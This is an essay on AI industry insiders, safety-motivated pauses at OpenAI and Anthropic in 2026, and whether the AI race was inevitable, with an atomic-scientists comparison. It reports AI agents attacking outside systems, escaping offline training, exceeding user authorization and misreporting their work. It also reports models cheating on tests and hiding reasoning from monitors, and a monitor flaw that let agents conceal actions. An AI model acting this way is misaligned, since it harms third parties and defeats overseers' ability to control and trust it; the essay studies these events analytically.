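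OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to a headline collected by The AI Daily Brief. The signers clearly caused that, since without them there would have been no letter to endorse. But the companies gave up little by endorsing it. The letter asked the government to act, and a company that fears being overtaken has good reason to support a limit that would also bind its rivals.

The letter may have had more effect on how the companies talked. OpenAI soon described its own slowdown as "pacing", and Amodei titled a September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". But Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) noted in early December that no new laws or real enforcement had followed in the eleven weeks since that essay.

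### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI's first restrictions probably came before the letter. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety.

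OpenAI gave slightly different explanations for the pause. It said that after the incident it was acting on its commitment to slow or stop unsafe development. But it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and also cited the hacking abilities of its unreleased Astra model. Pachocki used the announcement to argue for ways of coordinating the pace of development across companies and countries. OpenAI also moved its safety and alignment work to the new, more secure systems before other research, which suggests that people with those priorities had some say. But no public record shows who argued for the pause, who opposed it or whether anyone changed a colleague's mind.

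The incident probably did more than the insiders to make OpenAI pause training. The company employed much the same people in May, when one of its teams saw the first warning signs, but it kept training. It paused in July, after its agents attacked another company.

Anthropic announced at the end of August that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that Anthropic, like OpenAI, had reported test models getting into outside systems. Fortune (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that some of its senior leaders and many of its employees had signed the pacing letter, so those leaders didn't need much persuading, but Anthropic did not say that the letter had led to the pause. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee and co-founder of an AI standards nonprofit, told Fortune that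 the slowdowns were a good first step. He wanted pacing that outsiders could predict and verify, and said serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

OpenAI's monitoring did better on September 20, when an agent that was supposed to be training offline reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the system raised an alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then suspended training of its most capable models, along with tests and other uses that involved tools. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that OpenAI used teams of agents to look for ways out of its research systems, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on October 1, after 11 days.

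Here a safeguard built by employees caught a real failure, which is fairly close to the clearest evidence an insider could hope for. Safety researchers had spent years developing ways to monitor models, so OpenAI had something to extend when it needed to. But after July, almost any company would have extended its monitoring, whoever worked there. The safeguard also had flaws. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting the safeguards in use, though the two organizations had not verified this.

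### The model that failed its safety tests

On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding product the following month. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to a quotation in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was not good enough at staying within what users had authorized or at telling them accurately what it had done. It also did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

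Jain described a trade-off between persistence and safety. OpenAI wanted a model that was less likely to give up on difficult tasks, but such a model may also do things nobody has authorized. OpenAI's agents had done this in a more extreme way in July, when they continued to attack outside systems after getting stuck on their assigned tasks.

This case has the best evidence of insider influence among the pauses and delays of 2026. A named safety official gave specific test results as the reason, and the company lost a product launch the day before its annual developer conference. The test results alone did not force the decision, since leaders could have released the model with a warning.

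OpenAI may have had other reasons to shelve GPT-6.1, though. Businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so a company interested only in sales might have done the same. OpenAI was also in the middle of its September pause, and releasing a less obedient model that autumn would have been embarrassing. The delay was short, too. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, two to seven weeks after customers might have had GPT-6.1.

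### New pressure in November

A week later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to describe growing alarm inside both companies. Many employees thought the most powerful unreleased models were too unsafe to release, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarizes their two main worries. One is that reinforcement learning can teach models to cheat on their tests and get around safeguards. The other is that models increasingly hide their reasoning or give explanations meant to satisfy their monitors. If that is right, the monitoring that worked in September may become less reliable as models improve.

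On November 30 Amodei confirmed some of the report, saying that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed the start of pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model. The delay was at least six weeks, which he called "very substantial" because the leading American developers usually trail one another by only a few months, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. He said the delay could grow if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security.

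Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* shows that Anthropic had already told Axios about delaying pretraining when the Axios report came out, so the report did not cause what appears to be the same delay. Concern among the staff may have contributed. Anthropic also had political reasons to show restraint, since Democrats had just done well in the midterm elections and Amodei was asking Congress for new safety laws. But the company had sold shares to the public only two weeks earlier, and new shareholders usually want the next product sooner, so the delay looks like a real sacrifice, though it is hard to say whose argument persuaded the company.

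Delaying training also addresses the danger from models used only inside a company, which blocking a release does not. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". If a fast takeoff begins with AI doing research inside a company, an insider who can stop only public releases may have no say over the models doing that research.

Testifying publicly before Congress could give worried employees another way to make their case without going through their employers, but they would need protection from losing their jobs. Representative Greg Casar said after the Axios report that the public deserved to hear directly from these employees, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

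### Whether something other than insiders explains the record

Security incidents explain the timing of the 2026 pauses better than insiders do, but they do not fully explain why the companies paused. A company whose agents attack somebody can repair the flaw and carry on training, so stopping for two weeks or 11 days is a separate decision. People who had argued for caution before the attack may have made that decision easier by having safeguards and tests ready. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's slowdown with Meta's acceleration in the same month. That difference might reflect the people in charge, but OpenAI's agents, not Meta's, had attacked Hugging Face.

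The law explains little so far. California requires developers to report serious incidents, but no regulator is known to have ordered any of these pauses. The prospect of a law better explains what the companies said in November. Reputation mattered most when OpenAI dropped its silence terms and when the companies endorsed the employees' letter. In both cases insiders put the company's reputation at risk, so reputation was how they influenced the companies and not really a competing explanation.

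Formal power has a poor record in these cases. Karnofsky's board seat produced no decision that outsiders can trace to him, and the board's vote to remove Altman was reversed after five days. OpenAI had also formally promised the Superalignment team a specific share of its computing power, but the team couldn't get it. Former employees with no formal authority won the most durable change. These few cases can't show that persuasion generally works better, partly because a director's private attempts to persuade a chief executive leave no public record, whether they succeed or fail. The possibility of a board vote may also influence a chief executive even if no vote is held.

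Jain's team had an intermediate level of authority. It could test a model and recommend against releasing it. This seems to work when the company's leaders already accept test results as a reason to wait, but it gives the team much less protection if the leaders stop accepting them.

Collective pressure can also work against the people who want more caution, as Altman's return showed. By 2026 more than a thousand employees across the industry were willing to ask for a slower pace, which suggests that opinion had changed. A plan that relies on the staff's leverage depends on what most of them want at the time, which a small group of worried insiders can't control.

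Most of the decisions that insiders might claim credit for were delays, and the delays have become shorter. OpenAI and Anthropic waited most of a year before releasing GPT-4 and Claude, while the delays in 2026 lasted from 11 days to about seven weeks. But progress was faster in 2026, so each week of delay probably mattered more.

Changes of direction have been rarer and have mostly concerned procedures. OpenAI dropped its silence terms, monitored more of its models' work and cut off internet access during training. These changes can remain useful after a pause ends. None of the cases shows insiders persuading a frontier developer to give up building more capable models, and OpenAI and Anthropic both planned to continue after their delays.

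The table grades the evidence that each decision happened because of people worried about safety. "Strong" means the public record shows that they caused the decision. "Moderate" means they were clearly involved, but another explanation fits about as well. "Weak" means another explanation fits better or their role is unclear. A strong grade does not mean that the decision made anyone much safer.

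| Evidence | Decision | Who may have caused it | What else could explain it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | OpenAI drops its non-disparagement terms, 2024 | Former employees, through the press | Legal risk | No public reversal |
| Strong on who, disputed on why | OpenAI's board removes Altman, 2023 | Four directors | A loss of trust unrelated to safety | Five days |
| Strong, but for words only | OpenAI and Anthropic endorse the pacing letter, 2026 | 1,134 employees | The companies' own wish for rules that bind rivals | No law by early December |
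| Moderate | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Safety testers | A poor product and an awkward moment | About seven weeks, until GPT-6.2 |
| Moderate | Anthropic holds back Claude, 2022 | Its founders | A young company not ready for customers | Most of a year |
| Moderate | OpenAI promises computing power for safety, 2023 | Sutskever and Leike | Recruitment and reputation | Under a year, apparently never met |
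| Weak | Anthropic delays pretraining, 2026 | Worried staff and leaders | Security needs and politics | At least six weeks |
| Weak | OpenAI pauses training twice, 2026 | Safety staff and Pachocki | The July and September incidents | Two weeks, then 11 days; extra monitoring continued |
| Weak | Anthropic pauses higher-risk training, 2026 | Staff and leaders who signed the letter | Its own security incidents | Several weeks |
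| Weak | OpenAI tests GPT-4 before release, 2022–23 | Safety staff | Product work and Microsoft's plans | About seven months |
| None found | Any OpenAI decision linked to the 2017 grant | Karnofsky | The founders' existing views | He held the seat for about four years |

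## The claim that the AI race would have happened anyway

People worried about AI played a significant part in founding and funding the companies that other worried people now try to slow down from the inside. Defenders of those founders and funders reply that somebody would have built powerful AI anyway, because computers were getting cheaper and large companies wanted the technology. This defense combines four claims, some of which can be true while others are false.

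| Claim | What it says | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Some AI race was bound to come | Groups with money and a motive that owed nothing to people worried about AI risk |
| Timing | It would have come at about the same time | Signs that those groups were about to do the same work |
| Intensity | As many developers would have raced as closely | Signs that other rivals would have taken the places of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic |
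| Caution | The leading companies would have cared as much, or as little, about safety | Signs that founders' beliefs make little difference to how a company behaves |

Showing that some AI race was coming doesn't answer the accusation that a founder brought dangerous AI sooner or added a competitor. To answer the first, the founder needs to show that dangerous AI would have arrived just as soon anyway, and to answer the second, that the race would have been just as intense. Similarly, it was almost certain that somebody would climb Mount Everest, but that doesn't show that it would have happened in 1953 regardless of who stayed at home, that as many expeditions would have competed, or that the climbers would have been as careful.

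### How worried people helped to start the three companies

In a 2009 talk, Shane Legg predicted superintelligence by 2030 and warned that people might not be able to control it. When someone in the audience asked how to stop it, he repeated the question and giggled. In *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* (Ferriss, 2026), Mallaby says this talk led to the founding of DeepMind, which Legg started with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010.

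They had trouble finding money. Mallaby writes, in a passage Ferriss quotes, that the closest Hassabis had come to landing a real investor was an eccentric financier who thought of AGI as "God's algorithm". According to the philosopher Émile Torres in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, Hassabis and Legg went on to speak at the 2010 Singularity Summit, a conference that Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded with the investor Peter Thiel and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Hassabis then asked Thiel for support, and Thiel put in $1.85 million.

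Jaan Tallinn, who made his fortune from Skype, also invested in DeepMind and became a director. According to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, he had doubted that AI was dangerous until he talked with Yudkowsky for four hours in March 2009. He has since pointed out, though, that his fund missed the first funding round and ended up with only about 1% of the company.

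OpenAI began partly as an answer to DeepMind. Altman was already arguing that AI was coming anyway in 2015, when he proposed to Musk that they get ahead of Google, DeepMind's owner. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* shows that in February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if it won. In a 2023 tweet, Altman credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind find money and being "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". Altman had first-hand knowledge, but Salon notes that he was partly teasing a critic, so the tweet is weaker evidence than the emails.

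Donors worried about AI also paid for much of OpenAI's early work. By OpenAI's account in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024), the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. If the second figure includes Open Philanthropy's $30 million, Musk and Open Philanthropy together gave around half of the total.

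Anthropic has the closest ties of the three. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to start it, partly because they thought OpenAI gave safety too little attention. Tallinn led the first funding round, of $124 million. He told Semafor that it was great to have a company focused on safety, but that "this is proliferation". A second round raised $580 million. According to Astral Codex Ten, most of this came from rationalists and effective altruists, two overlapping movements that take AI risk seriously. About $500 million of it came from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which received non-voting shares.

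A company can have close ties without depending on them. Tallinn has since argued that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that without him Anthropic would most likely have taken venture capital from the start. That is plausible for Anthropic in 2021 but much less so for DeepMind in 2010, when hardly any investor would fund a company that said it was building AGI. Thiel's $1.85 million investment in DeepMind may therefore have changed more than the far larger sums that went to Anthropic.

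### Whether the links changed the pace

Torres thinks it plausible that without the "doomers" there would be no AGI race today, which amounts to denying all four claims. The economist Tyler Cowen, who is much friendlier to AI development, agrees about their influence. In Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community*, he in effect calls them "the greatest accelerationists". He expects their warnings to lead to the national security establishment taking over AI, because voters already associate it with threats to survival. If he is right, the warnings could intensify a race between states even if they did not affect when it began.

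The most cited admission from inside the movement is in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Habryka and Pace, 2023). It contains messages from January 2023 in which Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace told users of their Berkeley office for people working on existential risk why they were closing it. Habryka wrote that the AI alignment, effective altruist and rationalist communities had played a substantial role in founding all three companies and seemed to have had "a quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines". He gave no figure for this effect, and he said he was quite uncertain whether a world without the three companies would be better. Pace objected more to a lack of caution than to speed. OpenAI and Anthropic did not seem to him to have the integrity and concern for risk that he cared about.

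Habryka suggested how the acceleration might have worked. Safety researchers, including Paul Christiano, did much of the early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. The technique helped turn raw text predictors into products such as ChatGPT. Habryka guessed that it removed an obstacle to selling AI and so caused a huge increase in investment.

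This is a good test of the timing claim because it concerns a specific invention. Any company with a language model had an obvious commercial reason to make it follow instructions. In 2021, Google researchers published a simpler method, which trained a model on many tasks written as instructions. It seems unlikely that a usable chatbot would have taken many more years. Still, ChatGPT attracted enormous investment, so even a year's delay would have postponed a lot of investment.

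Other people think safety advocates only slightly sped up AI work that many were already pursuing. Thinking machines were a standard topic in philosophy courses and science fiction, and Deep Blue's victory at chess in 1997 had made headlines. Researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio became interested in AI without Yudkowsky's help. If he had never introduced certain founders to certain funders, the founders might have met other funders a little later.

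The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a person's influence depends on how many others are trying to do the same thing. In 2010, people worried about AI did a small share of all AI research but a much larger share of the work aimed at general intelligence, which most researchers considered disreputable. By 2026, the largest technology companies were all pursuing general intelligence. One more recruit or investor could have made a large difference at the start, even if one more would make very little now.

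### What would have pushed the race along without them

Cheap computing is the best evidence that some race was coming. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton trained AlexNet, the image-recognition system that started the deep learning boom, on two graphics cards made for video games. Gamers had paid for that hardware and would have kept paying for better hardware whatever anyone believed about AI. Cottier's figures for GPT-3 and OPT-175B show that costs also fell quickly once large models existed. A model that only a few laboratories could afford one year would have been affordable to dozens a few years later.

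Large companies also wanted AI researchers early. In December 2012 Hinton and his two students auctioned their tiny company, and Google won with a bid of $44 million. Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind had also bid, so three large companies would still have competed for it without DeepMind. According to the OpenAI emails, by early 2016 Google was paying the researcher Ian Goodfellow $165,000 a year in cash and $600,000 in stock, Facebook was paying another researcher $800,000, and Apple was offering people $550,000 in cash. That September, Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million of computing for $10 million.

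These prices are imperfect evidence of what would have happened without safety advocates, since OpenAI and DeepMind were bidding for the same people. On the day OpenAI announced itself, Altman had heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone on OpenAI's staff, and he proposed raising their pay by $100,000 to $200,000. The large companies also mostly wanted AI for translation, speech and advertising, and a company can spend heavily on those without trying to build a general intelligence.

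Simultaneous discovery is another reason to doubt that individuals matter much. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), by William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people made independently. In AI, Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu found scaling laws for language models in 2017, more than two years before OpenAI published its better-known ones. But far fewer organizations were willing to bet on such ideas than had access to them. Baidu didn't go on to build GPT-3. Google invented the transformer, the design behind GPT-3, and by 2021 had a capable chatbot that it kept from the public.

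Cottier's six-month estimate for GPT-3 therefore supports the defense less than it seems to. He estimated how long the next developer would have taken if OpenAI had kept quiet, in a world where DeepMind and OpenAI already existed and had trained much of the talent.

In 2016, Sutskever told Musk that AI was waiting mainly for key ideas from top people, and that massive computing clusters mattered less. If he was right, the choices of a few dozen people could have moved the date by many years. The success of scaling since then suggests that he underrated computing, which supports the timing claim. But people still had to decide to spend money on that computing, and Sutskever was one of them.

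Politics can also delay a profitable technology for decades. Astral Codex Ten points to European rules on genetically modified crops and American restrictions on nuclear power, which effectively stopped those industries there. These cases don't refute the existence claim, since neither technology disappeared from the world.

### Competition between states

Governments are the remaining driver of the race, and some people think they make restraint by companies pointless. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) write that governments see AI as a route to military dominance and that voluntary pauses by industry "cannot change this reality". They also doubt that states would pause voluntarily, because a moratorium would take effect when tests found hazardous abilities, such as hacking, and armed forces want exactly those abilities. Nobody can yet verify such a pause,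 so each side would carry on for fear that the other was continuing in secret.

The argument bears on the existence claim from about 2025 onward. It has little bearing on 2010 or 2015, when no government was known to be trying to build superintelligence. States may have become interested partly because the companies showed them what was possible, in which case the founders may have helped cause the race between states. The history of the atomic bomb also shows that a state can enter a race by mistake, so a state's belief that a race exists doesn't establish that there was one to join.

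Hendrycks and colleagues don't regard the pace as fixed, either. They propose that each power deter the others from rushing to build superintelligence by threatening to sabotage their projects, with cyberattacks or, in the extreme, strikes on data centres. This assumes that threats can slow a state down. Their disagreement with Katzke and Futerman is about whether an agreement with inspections could also prevent a rush, with less danger.

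The evidence from the early years goes against the claim that the race would have been as intense anyway. OpenAI's founders set out to rival DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders created a rival to OpenAI. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, wrote to Musk in 2018 that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", so OpenAI's founders understood the danger of a close race while they were adding a competitor. Without OpenAI, the field in 2020 might have consisted mostly of large companies with profitable businesses to protect, such as Google, which had more to lose from an unreliable chatbot. The case against the claim is weaker by 2026. Companies in several countries entered once ChatGPT had shown how much money there was to make, and some of them would probably have done so after any similar success.

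### Estimates of the speed-up

When Habryka's message became public, readers tried to work out what "quite large" meant. A later discussion of a world without Yudkowsky and Bostrom produced another estimate.

| Estimated speed-up | Who gave it | Reason offered |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 12 months by 2025 | A commenter on the world without Yudkowsky | Many people were pursuing similar opportunities |
| Less than 4 years | A reader of Habryka's message | Late starters would have had better chips and caught up |
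| About 5 years on average | Another reader | None |
| 10 to 40 years | What a further reader had assumed people meant | None |
| More than 10 years (3% chance) | A reply in the same discussion | The details matter, but so large an effect is very unlikely |

The highest estimate is 80 times the lowest, and nobody backed any of them with a model or a historical comparison. Most were quick comments. The people who made these estimates also belong to the movement whose influence they were estimating, and they may overrate it out of pride or guilt.

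The estimate of less than four years has the most useful reasoning behind it, because it separates an early start from an early finish. Suppose safety advocates caused serious work on AGI to begin $s$ years earlier, and that later starters would have made up a fraction $c$ of the difference by using cheaper chips. AGI then arrives earlier by

$$a = (1-c)\,s$$

The reader granted a ten-year head start for the sake of argument and still thought AGI would have come less than four years later without it, so $c$ would be above 60%. That estimate is reasonable if progress depends mostly on hardware. If progress depends on a long series of insights, each building on the one before, later starters can't catch up as quickly and $a$ is closer to $s$. Someone could therefore agree with Torres that the race started because of the doomers and still think they brought AGI forward by only a year or two.

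An effect of several decades is hard to believe, because computing would have become cheap enough for somebody to try before then. The evidence is weak, and it doesn't favor any particular figure between a few months and about five years. The timing claim is therefore unproven, and a founder can't assume it when deciding whether to start a company.

### A quieter history

David Manheim, who studies AI policy, imagined what might have happened if nobody had taken AGI seriously. In his scenario, Yudkowsky never talks to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic don't exist. Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese laboratories develop language models as a dull but profitable cloud service. A model with the training compute of GPT-3.5 appears in 2025, about three years later than it actually did. One the size of GPT-4 follows in 2026 and costs several million dollars instead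 of a hundred million.

Then the companies notice that scaling works, and they have cheap chips and plenty of cash. By 2028 they have mostly caught up with the timeline in *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast in which AI automates AI research within a few years, and their slow start has made the later progress more explosive.

Safety gets far less attention along the way. A telephone company's AI learns to close complaints by telling customers that an engineer has visited and found no fault. The industry responds to failures like this with dashboards, and sells "variance control" where real companies advertise safety. People fix each mistake, but until the systems are running most of the infrastructure, they don't ask what would happen if the systems became much more capable.

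The scenario is consistent with the existence claim and contradicts the other three, at least for the first decade. It also reverses the usual criticism, because people who worried about AI would have made the industry more careful, though they would also have made it start earlier. Manheim says that the scenario is a story, not evidence.

The weakest assumption in Manheim's argument is that nobody else would have worried about AI. Manheim has to suppose that Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell never became concerned, which means removing much more than one community from the history. Alan Turing said in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and the mathematician I. J. Good later described an intelligence explosion. If several people can independently discover a scaling law, several can also notice that an AI smarter than its makers might be dangerous.

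But a company that hears the warning may not act on it. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, once called warnings about existential risk "irresponsible". Tallinn told Semafor in 2023 that Anthropic was far more safety-conscious than any other laboratory he had seen. Founders' beliefs seem to affect how much safety research a company does and whom it hires, so the caution claim is probably false.

It is less clear that such beliefs produce restraint. Tallinn had invested in AI companies to "displace money that doesn't care", and he was disappointed when Anthropic and the other laboratories he had funded didn't sign a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. "Plan A failed," he said. By then he thought that even conscientious companies had lost the ability to keep AI under control, and he wanted governments to cap the computing power used to train new models.

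### "If I don't, someone else will"

Founders, investors and engineers often apply the inevitability defense to themselves, saying that their own part makes no difference because somebody else would take their place. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the standard example in 1973. George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, can have a job in a laboratory that develops them. If he refuses, the job will go to a keener chemist, who will advance the research faster.

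When several developers are racing, each can truthfully say that the race would have happened without it. Suppose there are five companies. If any one of them closed, the other four would hire its staff and serve its customers, and AGI would arrive a month later. If all five closed, AGI would arrive ten years later. Each company can say that it has brought AGI forward by one month. Those claims add up to five months, but together the companies have brought AGI forward by 120 months, so no company takes responsibility for the other 115.

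The mistake is to add up effects that each company calculated on the assumption that the other four would carry on. Derek Parfit discussed this kind of error in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), arguing that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it makes no noticeable difference by itself. A company can't stop the race alone, but it can offer to stop if the others do, and the replaceability argument is no reason to withhold that offer.

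The argument is still correct when the position exists whether or not a particular person takes it, somebody else would fill it about as soon and behave no better, and her decision doesn't encourage others to join. George's job meets these conditions, although Williams thought George might rightly refuse it anyway because a person's own commitments matter.

The argument that it would have happened anyway comes fairly close to justifying Tallinn's investment in Anthropic. Other investors would probably have supplied the money, and they would have been less likely than Tallinn to spend the profits on AI safety. But his involvement may have reassured worried recruits. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had written about AI risk for years, turned down a chance to invest, mainly because he didn't want to signal approval of the company's plans.

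Altman's argument for getting ahead of Google fails because OpenAI didn't replace Google's project, so the two projects ended up competing with each other. The argument would have been a good reason to take over Google's project.

In 2022, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, applied the argument to protest. He argued that activists who shamed AI companies into slowing down would mostly affect the ones capable of shame, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that companies that cared less would then take the lead. He asked whether people would rather have superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040 or from Facebook in 2044, and added China in 2048 as another possibility.

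This version is better than a flat claim that nothing would change, because it allows for the replacement being later and worse. Its answer depends entirely on the dates, which Alexander said he had made up. He said that if they were 2030 and 2060, the extra thirty years might transform alignment research so thoroughly that even sceptics would pay attention. Without evidence for the length of the delay, the argument can support either choice.

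### What a few months would cost

Suppose the race really was inevitable, and worried people only moved the whole of it forward by six months. That could still do a lot of harm. If the amount of safety research doubles every two years, the last six months before AGI contain a large part of all the work anyone will have done. Losing them reduces the total by

$$1 - 2^{-0.5/2} \approx 16\%$$

Marginal Revolution says that without progress there is no real interest in safety. If safety research does grow because AI is advancing, faster progress also brings some of that research forward, so the loss is smaller. Legislatures and treaty negotiators probably can't speed up as easily, so they would lose most of the six months.

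The expected death toll from accelerating AI depends on how much the lost time would have helped. If each extra year of preparation would lower the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, accelerating AI by six months raises it by half a point, which is about 41 million expected deaths among the 8.2 billion people now alive. The benefits of AI would also come sooner. Roughly 31 million people die in any six months, so if advanced AI prevented a tenth of those deaths, the acceleration would save about 3 million people. On these invented figures, the harm is more than ten times the benefit. But if a year of preparation lowers the risk by only a twentieth of a point, the expected deaths fall to 2 million and the acceleration saves lives on balance. Anyone who also counts future generations will give the extinction risk much more weight.

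An early start can look better if later developers would have caught up quickly. With a ten-year head start that brings AGI forward by four years, researchers lose ten years in which they had no serious systems to study and gain six in which they do. Let $v$ be the value to safety of a year with real systems, compared with a year without them. The early start helps when

$$v > \frac{s}{s-a}$$

If a ten-year head start brings AGI forward by four years, $v$ has to be above about 1.7, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord's guess of "several times" would easily meet that. If a five-year head start also brings AGI forward by four years, $v$ has to be above 5, which is much harder to believe. If the start and finish both come six months earlier, researchers lose those six months and gain no extra time with real systems. The calculation also assumes that developers use the additional years for safety as well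 as they would in a less crowded field, which is doubtful if the people who started the race early also made it more competitive.

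## The atomic scientists as a test of all four defenses

The physicists who worked on nuclear fission between 1939 and 1945 faced choices much like those of people who plan for a fast takeoff. They tried to keep results secret, took posts in a weapons project, and then tried to influence how governments would use the weapon. Most justified the work by the worst case, in which only Hitler had an atomic bomb, and many believed that somebody would build one anyway. Historians have since worked through much of the American, German and Soviet record, so these arguments can be checked against what happened.

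### Szilard's attempt to stop publication

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, in which a neutron breaks up an atom, the atom releases two more neutrons, and those break up two more atoms. He worried about bombs from the start. In 1935 he suggested that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries, but leading British physicists thought the reaction wouldn't work and disliked scientific secrecy.

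In January 1939 Szilard learned in New York that chemists in Germany had split the uranium atom. He urged secrecy on Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who replied "Nuts!" The historian Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that both men wanted to be conservative. Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction because it was unlikely, while Szilard took it to mean planning for the worst case, by assuming that a chain reaction would work and taking every precaution.

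A chain reaction was possible only if uranium released neutrons when it split. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published evidence on March 16 that it did. The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing, but Szilard persuaded Fermi to have their papers held back. On March 31 one of Szilard's friends cabled Paris with a plan. Authors would still send papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but the journals wouldn't print them until it was safe. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists and Niels Bohr agreed to support the plan, though Bohr doubted it would work.

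Joliot refused because his group couldn't believe that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees, and because the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power if others published first. An inaccurate press report had also given them the impression that the Americans had already announced the discovery. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American history published in 1945, instead attributes his refusal to a letter in a physics journal. Weart thinks the French might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written to them.

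On April 22 the French published an estimate that each split atom released between three and four neutrons. This was too high, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. One of them warned the British government, and others wrote to two German ministries. Both countries soon had official research programs.

American physicists did eventually censor themselves. In the summer of 1940, with German troops overrunning France, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin asked journal editors to send papers on fission to his committee first. He expected to publish the withheld papers later with their original dates, so the physicists would still get credit. Within a few weeks his committee controlled everything American journals printed about fission, with no government involvement.

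### The graphite measurement

The most disputed of the withheld results was about carbon. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In the spring of 1940 Fermi found that carbon absorbs very few, so graphite might work as a moderator. Szilard asked him to keep the measurement secret. Fermi lost his temper, but agreed when George Pegram, a senior colleague, also asked him to.

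The following January Walther Bothe in Heidelberg measured much higher absorption. German physicists gave up on graphite and relied on heavy water, which was so scarce that they never had enough. In 1976 Weart suggested that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, argue that Germany's problem was its materials and not Bothe's measurement. They compare wartime figures for how readily carbon captures slow neutrons, where lower is better:

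| Source of the figure | Carbon's absorption (millibarns) |
|---|---|
| Werner Heisenberg's prediction, 1939 | 3.0 |
| Fermi's measurement, 1940 | 3.0 |
| Bothe's measurement, 1941 | 7.5 |
| American remeasurement, 1942 | 4.9 |
| Modern simulation | 3.15 |
| Highest workable value, by a German calculation | 7.8 |

Fermi's figure was nearly right, but probably by luck, because errors in his method made the absorption look lower than it was. Bothe's was too high mainly because his graphite contained boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. His graphite was the purest that German industry made in bulk, but it had nearly five times as much neutron-absorbing impurity as the best graphite in Fermi's first reactor. American graphite manufacturers had found an exceptionally pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania. Germany had stopped receiving American coke in January 1940 and needed its own coke for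 steel.

Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen detected the boron in April 1941 without Fermi's help, and the German army took it into account when it reviewed the program in February 1942. The army still ruled out carbon because it thought a purer kind was practically impossible to make.

Publication would therefore have given the Germans a number that Heisenberg had already guessed, and a reason to suspect impurities some months sooner. That could still have mattered, because the army was more interested in the project in 1940, and confirmation that carbon worked might have persuaded it to look for better graphite. A Siemens manager claimed after the war that his company could have supplied a small amount. But the claim that this secret alone kept Germany from a reactor is much weaker than it looked in 1976. Withholding the number was prudent anyway, because it did little harm beyond delaying some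 scientific credit.

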